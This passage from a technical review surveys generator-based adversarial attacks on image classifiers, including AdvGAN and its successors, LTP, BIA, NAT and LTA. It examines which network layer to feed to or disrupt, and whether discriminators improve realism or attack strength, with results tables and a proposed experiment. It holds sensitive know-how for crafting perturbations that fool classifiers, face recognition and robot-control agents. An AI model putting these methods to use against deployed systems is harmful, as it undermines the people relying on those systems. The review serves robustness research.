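| Adversarially trained classifier | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under the feature attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.52% (100 steps) | 90.78% |
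| CIFAR-10 | 47.41% (10 steps) | 47.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.01% (10 steps) | 22.87% |

The feature attack clearly beat the image attack only on MNIST, where it fooled the classifier on about 170 more of the 10,000 test images. It worked best with features from early layers. Of the layers Kumari and colleagues sampled, the first gave the best results on MNIST and CIFAR-100, and the second on CIFAR-10.

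## Does it matter which internal layer is used?

AdvGAN++ uses features from only the classifier's last convolutional layer, so its results can't show whether another layer would have worked better. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021), *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) and *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) all examine the role of layers in generator attacks, but their generators take ordinary pixels as input, so none of them varies the layer that feeds the generator.

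An attack can use internal representations in three ways:

- As the generator's input. AdvGAN++ does this.
- As the thing to disrupt. The generator receives pixels, and its training loss rewards changes to the classifier's features at a chosen layer.
- As a space to search. The attacker encodes the image with a pretrained generative model, changes the code and decodes it into a new image.

The best layer to use as the generator's input may not be the best layer to disrupt. A classifier's first layer keeps nearly all the information in an image, which could make it a good input. But a small perturbation barely changes that layer's output, so it may be a poor layer to disrupt. Kumari and colleagues found that their feature attack worked best with early layers, but this is evidence about which features to disrupt and doesn't show which layer makes the best input.

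### Training a generator to disrupt a layer

Nakka and Salzmann's method, usually called LTP, trains a generator against a surrogate classifier with fixed weights. The original image x passes through the surrogate up to layer l, which outputs the features f_l(x). The generator also receives x and outputs a whole image, which the program clips to within the perturbation budget of x. The clipped image x′ then passes through the same layers, and training maximises the squared distance between the two sets of features:

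L_feat = ‖f_l(x) − f_l(x′)‖²

LTP's loss uses no labels or discriminator. It relies on the later layers to turn badly disrupted features into a wrong prediction, so the attack is untargeted. Unlike AdvGAN's margin loss, it has no stopping point, so LTP may push images well past the surrogate's decision boundary.

Nakka and Salzmann compared LTP with two earlier generator attacks whose losses use the classifier's final output. GAP (2018) uses cross-entropy, and CDA (2019) uses a version of cross-entropy that compares the outputs for the original and altered images. All the generators trained on ImageNet with a budget of 10 out of 255. The table gives the average fooling rate on four ImageNet classifiers other than the surrogate:

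| Surrogate | GAP | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.5% | 58.5% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.3% | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 88.0% | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 94.9% |
| SqueezeNet | 62.6% | 66.3% | 83.0% |

The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, so it includes images the classifier got wrong before the attack and right afterwards. This is unlikely to explain LTP's lead, because the fooling rate is calculated the same way for all three attacks.

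LTP's lead over CDA grows when the training images are unlike the images under attack. When generators trained on chest X-rays attacked ImageNet photographs, LTP averaged 62.0% and CDA 40.6%, including results on the surrogate. LTP's images also transferred to object detectors, which perform a different task. With a budget of 16, LTP's ImageNet-trained generators reduced the detectors' mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 62.7 to 9.3, while CDA reduced it to 14.4.

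LTP did not help against the strongest defence in the test, a classifier trained on PGD images. With SqueezeNet as the surrogate for all three methods and a budget of 16, LTP raised the error rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for GAP and 5.4 for CDA. The features that ordinary classifiers share may matter less to a classifier trained to resist small changes.

Attackers can also disrupt a middle layer without a generator. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) adjust an existing adversarial image to increase its effect on one layer. They report that an attacker can choose a suitable layer without knowing anything about the target classifiers.

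### Which layer is best to disrupt?

The table above can't isolate the effect of the layer, because LTP also differs from GAP and CDA in the form of its loss. Nakka and Salzmann therefore ran a second comparison that kept the feature-distance loss and changed only the layer. They tried about five layers in each of the five surrogates, with 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a comics collection or a paintings collection. The budget against ImageNet classifiers was again 10.

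Nakka and Salzmann found that the same layer worked best for a given surrogate in almost every case, whichever classifier they attacked. In VGG-16 it was the eighth of 13 convolutional layers, and in ResNet-152 it was the third of four stages. The one exception was a VGG-16 generator, which did best with a slightly later layer when used against object detectors. They plot the fooling rates instead of listing them, so the ranking of the layers is clearer than the exact gaps between them. They also warn that the chosen layers may not be optimal, since attacking several at once could work better.

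Their explanation for the success of middle layers starts with what each layer detects. Early filters respond to edges and colours, middle filters to textures, and late filters to whole objects. Different networks detect edges and textures in much the same way, while the late features depend more on the architecture and the task.

They avoid the early layers because disrupting them takes a larger perturbation. A filter in VGG-16's first layer receives only 27 values, from 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. A filter in the eighth convolutional layer responds to an area of 60 by 60 pixels, or 10,800 values. Many tiny changes can therefore add up to a large shift in the middle of the network, for the same reason that large images are more vulnerable to FGSM.

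Nakka and Salzmann also measured how similar the layers of different networks are, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares how two layers arrange the same set of images, and a higher score means more similar arrangements. These are some of the scores between DenseNet-121 and the other two networks:

| Layers compared | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| First layers sampled | 0.71 | 0.69 |
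| Layers chosen for the attack | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Last layers sampled | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Most similar pair of any depth | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The VGG-16 column fits the explanation well, because similarity falls sharply in the last layers. The ResNet-152 column fits less well. ResNet-152's last layer is almost as similar to DenseNet-121's as the chosen layers are to each other, and the most similar pair comes from an earlier part of both networks. Similarity between networks therefore can't be the whole reason. A good layer to attack is probably also one that a small perturbation can change a lot and whose changes affect the final answer.

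### When the target classifier has different classes

Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who knows even less. The generator trains on ImageNet, but the target classifier may distinguish bird species or car models, and the attacker has no access to its training data and cannot query it. Their method, BIA, minimises the cosine similarity between the features of the original and altered images. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitudes.

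In VGG-16, BIA attacks the output of the third pooling layer, immediately before the convolution that LTP attacks. In ResNet-152, BIA uses the end of the second stage and LTP the end of the third. Both studies call these middle layers, but in the standard ResNet-152 the second stage ends after 11 of the 50 residual blocks and the third after 47. The term "middle layer" is therefore not a reliable guide for choosing a layer in a new network.

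Zhang and colleagues found that the best depth depends on the target. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, disrupting the end of the first stage worked best against classifiers for small or simple images, such as those in CIFAR-10. The end of the second stage worked best against classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. Deep layers, including the end of the last stage, worked better against other ImageNet classifiers. They conclude that simple features are more alike across different kinds of images than complex features are.

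Their results with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate show the same dependence on the target. The table gives the target classifiers' average accuracy, so a lower number is better for the attacker. CDA's loss uses the final output, BIA attacks the second dense block, and the budget is 10:

| Target classifiers | No attack | CDA | BIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 itself | 75.75% | 0.63% | 6.45% |
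| Seven ImageNet classifiers, including DenseNet-169 | 74.17% | 12.39% | 12.05% |
| Four classifiers for small or simple images | 85.42% | 65.14% | 66.73% |
| Nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft | 90.85% | 61.91% | 29.23% |

Attacking the final output works better when the surrogate is also the target. Across all seven ImageNet classifiers, BIA and CDA perform about equally. BIA does much better on birds, cars and aircraft, where ImageNet's class boundaries help little, but CDA does slightly better on the small or simple images.

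Nakka and Salzmann found that disrupting the last layers made attacks transfer worse to other ImageNet classifiers, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. Differences in their methods could explain this. They measured feature change differently, and Nakka and Salzmann trained on 10,000 images for their comparison, while Zhang and colleagues usually trained on 1.2 million. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet averages also include the surrogate itself, which favours deep layers, although it is only one of seven classifiers. An attacker can't rely on either ranking without testing it on their own surrogate and kind of target.

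The larger differences between layers are probably not due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues trained BIA five times against VGG-16 with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the accuracy was between 0.2 and 1.9 points, depending on the target. But a difference of one or two points between layers in a single run could easily be due to chance.

How the loss uses a layer can matter as much as the layer's depth. One version of BIA averages all the channels at each position in the attacked layer, then gives more weight to the positions where that average is strongest. With the layer unchanged, this reduced the classifiers' average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft from 46.5% to 36.4% over the four surrogates.

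### Disrupting a single channel

Nakka and Alahi go further by attacking one channel of one layer. They call each channel a neuron, and their loss is LTP's squared distance restricted to channel j:

L_j = ‖f_l^j(x) − f_l^j(x′)‖²

Training again maximises it. The surrogate is VGG-16, and the layer is the 512-channel one that LTP uses. Nakka and Alahi first trained 512 generators, one per channel, on about 3% of ImageNet. Each took 15 minutes, for a total of 128 hours. They kept the 40 generators that best fooled DenseNet-121 and trained those on the full dataset.

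They then tested the generators on 41 ImageNet classifiers, far more than the handful in the earlier studies. The budget was 10, and all three methods in the table used VGG-16 as the surrogate. The last column counts an image as a success if any of ten generators fools the classifier:

| Target classifiers | BIA | LTP | NAT, one generator | NAT, ten generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 64.8% | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% |
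| 7 transformers | 18.9% | 15.5% | 25.0% | 44.9% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 32.7% | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% |

With a single generator, NAT leads LTP by 12.5 points on the convolutional networks, even though both attack the same layer with the same kind of loss. LTP leads CDA by 13.1 points when VGG-16 is the surrogate, though on a different set of targets. Choosing the right channel within a layer may therefore matter about as much as moving the attack from the output to the middle of the network.

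Part of NAT's lead comes from having 512 candidates to choose from. DenseNet-121 is used both in the selection and as a target, but without it, NAT's lead on the convolutional networks would rise from 12.5 points to 12.9.

The attacker can also select the channels without DenseNet-121. When Nakka and Alahi used VGG-16 itself, the success rates with 40 generators were within about two points of the original ones. They tested only one layer of one surrogate, so the study can't show whether other layers contain better channels.

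### The same pattern for every image

Nakka and Alahi first observed that the LTP and BIA generators add nearly the same pattern to every image. For VGG-16, the pattern is a texture of small circles. LTP left about 424 of the attacked layer's 512 channels largely unaffected. It strongly disrupted one channel and moderately disrupted a few others, most of which respond to similar circular textures.

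The loss functions may encourage this. Suppose a layer has four features, all equal to 1, and the perturbation can add a total of 4 to them. Adding 1 to each gives (2, 2, 2, 2), which has a squared distance of 4 from the original. Adding all 4 to one feature gives (5, 1, 1, 1), which has a squared distance of 16. BIA's cosine similarity stays at 1 in the first case, because the direction is unchanged, and falls to 0.76 in the second. Both losses therefore reward a large change to one feature over small changes to many.

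If a generator adds the same pattern to every image, it makes little use of its input. Giving it features from any layer instead of pixels would change little, because it could ignore those too. A single fixed perturbation might work almost as well as the generator. The diversity in NAT also comes from training many generators on different channels, rather than from one generator adapting to each image.

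A simple way to test how much the image-specific part of a perturbation contributes would be to add the perturbation made for one image to another. If the success rate barely fell, that part would be contributing very little. Visual similarity between perturbations isn't enough to show this, because patterns that look alike can still affect a classifier differently.

The observation applies less directly to AdvGAN++, whose decoder needs image-specific features to rebuild the photograph. LTP's generator also outputs a whole image, but clipping restores the original content. The features in AdvGAN++ may therefore be essential for reconstruction but contribute little to the attack. Targeted attacks or smaller budgets may also require perturbations that depend more on the image.

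### Searching inside a generative model

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) search the internal representation of a model unrelated to the classifier. They use the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its encoder compresses a 256-by-256-pixel colour image into a latent code of 4,096 numbers, and its decoder turns the code back into an image.

The attack, LTA, starts from the code of the original image and adjusts it over 150 steps. At each step it decodes the image, resizes and crops it in four random ways, and measures the surrogate's cross-entropy loss. The gradient passes back through the surrogate and the decoder to the code. Every ten steps, the attack smooths the accumulated changes. LTA repeats this process from scratch for each image, rather than training a generator as AdvGAN does.

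Shaar and colleagues tested LTA on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives average success rates over nine classifiers, including the surrogate:

| Surrogate | Best earlier attack in the test | LTA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| VGG-16 | 79.3% | 98.4% |

The gains are largest on transformers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 71.3% of images, while the best earlier attack reached 49.5%. Shaar and colleagues attribute this to the decoder favouring smooth, large-scale changes, which different architectures are more likely to share.

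These results are hard to compare with others because LTA has a nominal limit of 16 out of 255 but doesn't clip the image to it. The loss instead includes a penalty of 10 times the average amount by which pixel changes exceed the limit. If every value changed by twice the limit, the penalty would be only 0.63. Reducing the probability of the true label from 50% to 1% raises the cross-entropy by 3.9, so exceeding the limit can improve the loss far more than the penalty worsens it. The autoencoder also reproduces images imperfectly, which could put some pixels over the limit before the attack starts.

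Even with equal budgets, the comparison wouldn't isolate the benefit of the latent space, because the random resizing and the smoothing could also improve transfer. It also provides no evidence about which classifier layer to feed to a generator.

*ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) is harder to classify. Its title refers to "latent adversarial searches", but Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry formulate the problem as a search over images, using only the target classifier's output probabilities. They aim to find a varied set of adversarial images instead of just one.

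ATLAS trains one model to predict how adversarial an input is and a second to estimate and correct the first one's errors. It then queries the target near the predicted edge of the adversarial region and inside it, and retrains on the results. In tests on mathematical functions with 100 variables, the region to find made up 5% of the space and the limit was 650 queries. Using 50 of those queries for error correction raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.163 to 0.322 on one function and from 0.003 to 0.288 on another.

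Gibson and colleagues also report that ATLAS produces more representative sets of attacks than three other query-based methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Because ATLAS treats the classifier as a black box, it doesn't compare internal layers.

### How to test the generator's input

A controlled experiment would change only the generator's input. A ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10 would be a convenient target because an experimenter could compare early, middle and late features from its three stages, which output 16 channels of 32×32, 32 channels of 16×16, and 64 channels of 8×8.

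Every generator should output a perturbation rather than a whole image, so that late features aren't penalized for making the picture harder to rebuild. A small adapter could convert each set of features to the same dimensions, letting every generator use an identical decoder. The perturbations should be clipped to the same budget, and the attack loss, training images and number of updates should also be the same.

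For each of the three depths, the generator would receive one of these inputs:

- features from the trained classifier, with its weights fixed
- features from an untrained copy of the classifier, also with fixed weights
- features from an untrained copy whose weights train together with the generator

The untrained fixed copy tests whether the classifier's learned features help, or whether any network of that shape would work as well. The trainable copy is equivalent to a generator that receives pixels and has to learn its own features. It has more weights to adjust, so if the trained classifier's fixed features still gave better results, that would be strong evidence that they make the attack easier to learn.

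A tenth generator would receive the same constant input for every image, so it could learn only one fixed perturbation. Using five random seeds for each of the ten versions would require training 50 generators, which is manageable for images this small.

Success rates should count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. AdvGAN already succeeded on 94.7% of images against an undefended ResNet-32 at the usual perturbation budget, so an improvement would be hard to detect. The experiment should therefore include a smaller budget and an adversarially trained classifier, and test transfer to other architectures. Repeating it with LTP's feature-distance loss would show whether the best input depends on which layer the loss disrupts.

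If late features beat early ones only when they come from the trained classifier, the choice of input layer matters for the reason AdvGAN++ proposes. If the constant input works as well as every other input, the layer can't matter in that setting, because the attack doesn't need information about the individual image.

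## Does the discriminator make the images more realistic or the attack stronger?

The discriminator in AdvGAN is meant to keep the altered images realistic. LTP and the methods that followed it fool classifiers well without one. When Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN without its discriminator, they reported only how often the attack succeeded, and their test of realism with human viewers included no images made that way. Later studies suggest that a discriminator mostly improves how the images look and does little to strengthen the attack, though few of these studies isolate its effect.

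### Three losses on MNIST

Xiao and colleagues trained generators with three different losses, all at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3:

| Loss | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attack term and the perturbation's L2 norm | 86.2% |
| Attack term and hinge term | 91.1% |
| Full loss, with the discriminator | 98.3% |

They don't name the classifier, but 98.3% is also their main result for model C, so that was probably the target.

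Adding the discriminator cut the failure rate from 8.9% to 1.7%. This is a little surprising, because the realism term doesn't reward fooling the classifier. If training always reached the lowest possible loss, and both versions gave the attack and size terms the same weights, the generator trained without a discriminator would have the lowest possible sum of those two terms. A generator trained with a discriminator could then have a lower attack term only if its size term were higher. So part of the gain may come from larger perturbations, which the limit allows, since AdvGAN's average change on MNIST was only about half of it. Xiao and colleagues don't give the perturbation sizes for the three losses.

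Real training rarely reaches the lowest possible loss, so the discriminator could also help during training. Unlike the margin loss, the realism term still provides a gradient for an image that already fools the classifier. It may also favour changes that follow the strokes of the digit, which might work better on new images than scattered dots. Xiao and colleagues noticed that AdvGAN's perturbations somewhat highlight the original digit, but they didn't test whether this matters.

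The weights are another possible explanation. The full loss has adjustable weights, α and β, while the formulas for the two reduced losses have none. Suppose the margin loss for an image is 3.0, and fooling the classifier, which reduces that loss to 0, takes a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4. With equal weights, the L2 version's total loss is 4 if it fools the classifier and 3 if it leaves the image unchanged, so training favors leaving the image unchanged. With a weight of 0.1 on the norm, the total loss for fooling the classifier is only 0.4. A better choice of weight might have closed some of the gap without any discriminator.

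Xiao and colleagues give one figure per loss and no measure of spread, so each figure may come from a single training run. If they counted all 10,000 test images, random variation in the choice of images would account for well under one percentage point. Random variation between training runs is harder to rule out. When Zhang and colleagues repeated BIA with five random seeds, the standard deviation was at most 1.9 points, which is small compared with a gap of 7.2 points. But BIA has no discriminator, and GAN training is less stable. I think the MNIST result is decent evidence that the discriminator helped this generator, but weak evidence that it helps generators in general.

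### Could people pick out the altered photographs?

For the human study, Xiao and colleagues used the 100 photographs from their ImageNet test. AdvGAN had made the classifier, Inception-v3, give each a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 0.01. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an altered photograph next to its original for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Fifty workers made 500 choices, about five per pair, and no worker made more than 20.

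Participants chose the adversarial image 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The published margin of ±1.96% looks too small, since a 95% margin for 500 independent choices is about ±4.4 points. The 1.96 may be a mistake, as it is the multiplier used to calculate that margin. With the wider margin, the true rate could be as low as 45%, which is what we would expect if people could spot the altered image in one pair out of ten and guessed on the rest.

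Based on this study, Wiyatno and colleagues describe the images as perceptually indistinguishable from real ones. Xiao and colleagues claim only that the images are about as realistic as the originals. Their claim is safer because a person can see that two photographs differ without finding either less realistic.

The bigger problem is that the workers saw no other attack at this budget. A budget of 0.01 is about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, and people may not notice any attack that small. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured when people start to notice. Participants increased a perturbation step by step until the photograph looked just noticeably different. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks.

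For FGSM noise on a photograph of a panda, the median participant stopped at an average change of about 4 levels per value. For PGD noise on a macaw, the typical change was about 2 levels. AdvGAN's limit lies between the two, and these participants could return to the original as often as they liked. The workers in AdvGAN's human study had only two seconds, so they might have been guessing on FGSM or PGD images as well. The study supports a claim about the realism of AdvGAN's images at a budget of 0.01, but it doesn't show that the discriminator is responsible for that realism.

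### Where pixel norms and human sight disagree

A discriminator could still be useful if it responds to one of the many things the pixel budget misses. Moving a white MNIST stroke one pixel to the side hardly changes how the digit looks, but it turns some black pixels white, so the L-infinity norm of the change is 1. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives small shifts and rotations as examples of changes that have a large norm but barely affect how an image looks. It also gives the opposite case, in which removing a few important edges has a small norm but changes what a person sees.

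Sen and colleagues found that the location of a change also affects how noticeable it is. They changed 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes when they reached 62 levels and the changes around the eyes when they reached 37. At the same strength, both patterns are the same size under any pixel norm.

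Researchers have designed other measures to come closer to human judgement. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images in small windows:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)] · [(2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)] · [(σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)]

The three factors compare brightness, contrast and local structure, and identical images score 1. μ is the average pixel value in a window, σ is the standard deviation, and σ₁₂ is the covariance between the two images. The constants C prevent division by values near zero.

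If a window has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, brightening every pixel by 0.1 lowers only the first factor and gives an SSIM of 0.98 (ignoring the constants). Raising half the pixels by 0.1 and lowering the other half by 0.1, in a fine pattern unrelated to the image, produces a perturbation with the same L2 and L-infinity norms but reduces SSIM to 0.33.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs two images through a trained network and measures how far apart their activations are at several layers, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity.

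Neither measure perfectly matches human perception. In Sen and colleagues' study, participants stopped at different SSIM scores for different perturbations, so SSIM also failed. The distance between features in Inception-v3's last hidden layer did worse, which is not very surprising, since the FGSM and PGD noise was designed to disturb that network. The pixel 3-norm, an unusual choice between L2 and L-infinity, fit best but still left a lot of variation. The study didn't test LPIPS, but *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that LPIPS correlated well with how easily people noticed seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths.

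The similarity measures SSIM and LPIPS compare an altered image with its original, which AdvGAN's discriminator never does. An attacker who wants the two images to look alike could add one of these measures to the loss.

### A hard limit instead of a discriminator

The simplest alternative is to keep every change too small to see. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, do this in the attack known as GAP. Despite the title, GAP has no discriminator. Its generator outputs a perturbation G(x), and the program multiplies it by

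min(1, ε / ‖G(x)‖)

before adding it to the image and clipping the result to valid pixel values. If ε is 10 levels and the largest change is 25, every change shrinks to 40% of its size, so a change of 5 becomes 2. Clipping the perturbation would have left the 5 alone. Scaling preserves the pattern, but one extreme pixel weakens all the others. Either way, the limit holds for every image, which no discriminator can guarantee.

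In untargeted attacks with a limit of 10, GAP changed the predicted label of 80.8% of ImageNet photographs for VGG-16 and 98.3% for Inception-v3. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, it averaged 89.1% over ten target classes. AdvGAN reached 100% at a quarter of that limit, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on 100 photographs, compared with 50,000 for GAP, and don't say which images they trained on for this test. The gap is too large to attribute to the discriminator without knowing more.

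Poursaeed and colleagues also tried adding a discriminator's loss when training a single perturbation for all images. They report "sub-optimal results" but give no figures.

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack*, argue that a discriminator is redundant when the perturbation is tiny, because fooling a discriminator isn't the same as fooling a person. Their generator also outputs a map that concentrates the perturbation on the main object. On CIFAR-10, their attack left all five classifiers less accurate than AdvGAN did, and its images had slightly higher SSIM in every case.

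On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, AdvGAN didn't change the accuracy of three of the five classifiers. The SSIM was 1.0, so the generator had apparently learned to output almost no perturbation. Better weights on the loss terms might have prevented this, and the baselines in this comparison look poorly tuned. PGD is normally much stronger than FGSM, but it left an undefended ResNet-18 with 78.4% accuracy, while FGSM left it with 8.9%. The two generators also have different losses and architectures, so the comparison can't isolate the discriminator's effect.

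### The same attack with and without a discriminator

Merrigan and Smeaton (2021), in *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*, come closer to isolating it. They wanted to let people alter their photographs before posting them, so that face-recognition systems can't match them. They adapted AdvGAN++ to attack FaceNet, which turns a face into a list of 128 numbers. The generator receives FaceNet's internal features and outputs a perturbation, and its attack loss moves the 128 numbers towards those of a chosen face, the actor Nicolas Cage's. They trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, and set aside 10,552 photographs from another collection for testing. Then they retrained without the discriminator:

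| | With discriminator | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Success against FaceNet | 98% | 98% |
| Success against VGGFace, not used in training | 99% | 97% |
| Success against FaceNet after blurring | 87% | 59% |
| Training time per epoch | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |

(Their text gives 96% for the first figure, but the table has 98%.) Training was also more stable without the discriminator and worked with a learning rate ten times higher. Merrigan and Smeaton conclude that a discriminator is unnecessary when the aim is imperceptible noise. With a looser limit on pixel changes, the images made without the discriminator quickly got worse, though the paper shows this only in pictures.

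Their discriminator gave every image, altered or not, a score of about 0.5, and they infer that it had learned nothing useful. In theory, a perfect generator would produce the same score, but some of their altered faces have visible flaws, so their inference is probably right. If so, removing this discriminator can't show what a working one would add. The 28-point drop after blurring is also hard to explain if the discriminator had learned nothing. The cause could be the change in training settings or ordinary variation between runs.

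The best numbers come from a different task. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, attack agents that control simulated robots from camera images. Their generator tries to reduce the reward the agent collects, and a discriminator compares altered camera images with clean ones. The budget is 8 out of 255 throughout, and the results are averages over ten random seeds. A lower reward means a stronger attack:

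| Task | No attack | With discriminator | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859.26 | 1.61 | 3.15 |
| Walker Walk | 944.28 | 35.74 | 22.64 |
| Walker Run | 718.15 | 17.09 | 22.44 |
| Reacher Hard | 870.90 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Hopper Stand | 849.60 | 1.25 | 3.10 |

The attack ruins the agent's performance with or without the discriminator. Removing the discriminator made the attack slightly weaker on four tasks and stronger on Walker Walk, but it had a much clearer effect on the images' appearance. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images, rose from 62.43 to 97.18, meaning the altered images were less like the clean ones. This measure is somewhat biased in the discriminator's favour, because FID and the discriminator both compare altered images as a group with clean ones. Huang and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the images.

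*AdvFaces* (2019) and *AdvBiom* (2023), two papers on attacking face recognition, both report that training without a discriminator produced visible artefacts, but they show example faces rather than measurements.

A discriminator can be essential to the attack when the target checks whether an image looks authentic. *SpoC* (2019) alters synthetic images so that a classifier attributes them to a particular camera model, which mostly requires imitating real photographs from that camera. Without the discriminator, the success rate was 48.13% against one classifier and below 15% against the other three.

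AdvGAN only has to make the target model give the wrong label, so the best reason to use a discriminator is to make the images look more realistic when the perturbation budget is large enough for people to see the changes. At a budget of 0.01, a hard limit on the perturbation may be enough to keep the images realistic. The claim that the discriminator also strengthens the attack is based mainly on one comparison on MNIST, and Huang and colleagues found no consistent gain in attack strength.

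## How have later versions changed AdvGAN?

Most later versions keep AdvGAN's discriminator but change other parts of the method. Some give the generator the target label as an input, so that one network can produce attacks for any target class. Others change the gradient used to train the generator, or have the generator build the perturbation in several steps.

### One generator for every target label

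Each AdvGAN generator can aim at only one label, so targeting every class in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, would take 100 generators. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a single generator, giving it a randomly chosen target label with each training image, and also redesigns the discriminator.

AI-GAN's discriminator has two outputs. One separates clean images from altered ones, as in AdvGAN. The other is a classifier that learns to give altered images their correct labels. It trains on the generator's images and on images from a PGD attack that runs during training, which should make it harder to fool. Writing x′ for x + G(x, t), the generator tries to maximise

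E[log P_f(t | x′)] + E[log P_D(t | x′)] − L_S

P_f(t | x′) is the probability that the target classifier gives the target label, and P_D(t | x′) is the probability that the discriminator's classifier gives it. L_S is high when the discriminator separates clean images from altered ones well. The generator therefore has to fool two classifiers, and the discriminator's classifier keeps adapting to it. If the target classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 90% and the discriminator's classifier gives it 20%, the gradients that reach their target-label logits have sizes of 0.1 and 0.8, so most of the generator's training signal comes from the discriminator's classifier.

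These are the results for targeted attacks, next to AdvGAN's from 2018. In the black-box columns, both methods use dynamic distillation:

| Classifier | AI-GAN, full access | AdvGAN, full access | AI-GAN, black-box | AdvGAN, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 99.14% | 97.9% | 96.04% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's network | 98.50% | 98.3% | 94.95% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 95.39% | 94.7% | 79.65% | 78.5% |
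| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.84% | 99.3% | 75.94% | 81.8% |

The AdvGAN columns follow Xiao and colleagues. Bai and colleagues print AdvGAN's two CIFAR-10 figures in reverse order in both settings, so in their tables AI-GAN seems to lose on ResNet-32 with full access and win on the Wide ResNet. In the original order, AI-GAN wins narrowly on ResNet-32 and loses by 3.5 to 5.9 points on the Wide ResNet. One AI-GAN generator can still roughly replace ten AdvGAN generators, which is the main purpose of the design.

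The 2020 paper gives an average success rate of 87.76% on CIFAR-100, which the abstract rounds to "around 90%". An extended version, *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), attributes that figure to a ResNet-32 and adds 90.48% for a ResNet-20 and 92.9% on 50 ImageNet classes. The perturbation limit was 8 out of 255 throughout. These are good results for a single generator with up to 100 targets, but the tests don't include AdvGAN, so they don't show how much the new discriminator contributes. AI-GAN's generator also starts with an encoder that has already learned to compress images without labels, and that alone could make a harder dataset manageable.

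The robust discriminator doesn't seem to help much against defended classifiers. On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, AI-GAN succeeded on 9.6% to 12.5% of images and ordinary PGD on 8.1% to 11.4%. The attacker made both sets of images against the undefended version.

Phan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *CAG*, solve the same problem with an embedding, a table of numbers that training adjusts along with the generator's weights. Each class has its own grid of numbers, as wide and high as the image. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a dog as a truck. The generator receives six layers:

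- the photograph's three colour channels
- the grid for "dog" and the grid for "truck"
- a class activation map, which shows how much each part of the photograph contributes to a classifier's score for "dog"

CAG has no discriminator, so it is more a relative of AdvGAN than a version of it. The program scales every perturbation to the same L2 norm, and the loss is

L = cross-entropy(t, f(x′)) + β · ‖M_y(x) − M_t(x′)‖₂

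M_y(x) is the activation map for the true label on the original photograph, and M_t(x′) is the map for the target label on the altered one. The second term rewards perturbations that make the classifier base its "truck" prediction on the same part of the image it previously used to predict "dog". Even after training, the attacker has to know each image's true label and run a classifier to compute its map, so CAG is less self-contained than AdvGAN at that stage.

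For ImageNet, the generator takes up 30 MB and the embedding 192 MB, whereas 1,000 separate generators of the same size would need about 30 GB. Phan and colleagues trained CAG against three ImageNet classifiers at once. With targets drawn from all 1,000 classes, it succeeded on 97.1% of images against those three and 93.4% against three others. Training 1,000 GAP generators was impractical, so they compared the two methods on five target classes, using the same network architecture for both. Against the unseen classifiers, CAG averaged 94.6% and GAP 85.7%, so sharing one network between all the labels evidently didn't hurt transfer.

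CAG also sets a random part of each perturbation to zero during training, so that the attack can't depend on a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, zeroing 30% of each perturbation raised the average success rate on five other classifiers from 83.8% to 89.2%. PGD averaged 38.0% on the same classifiers.

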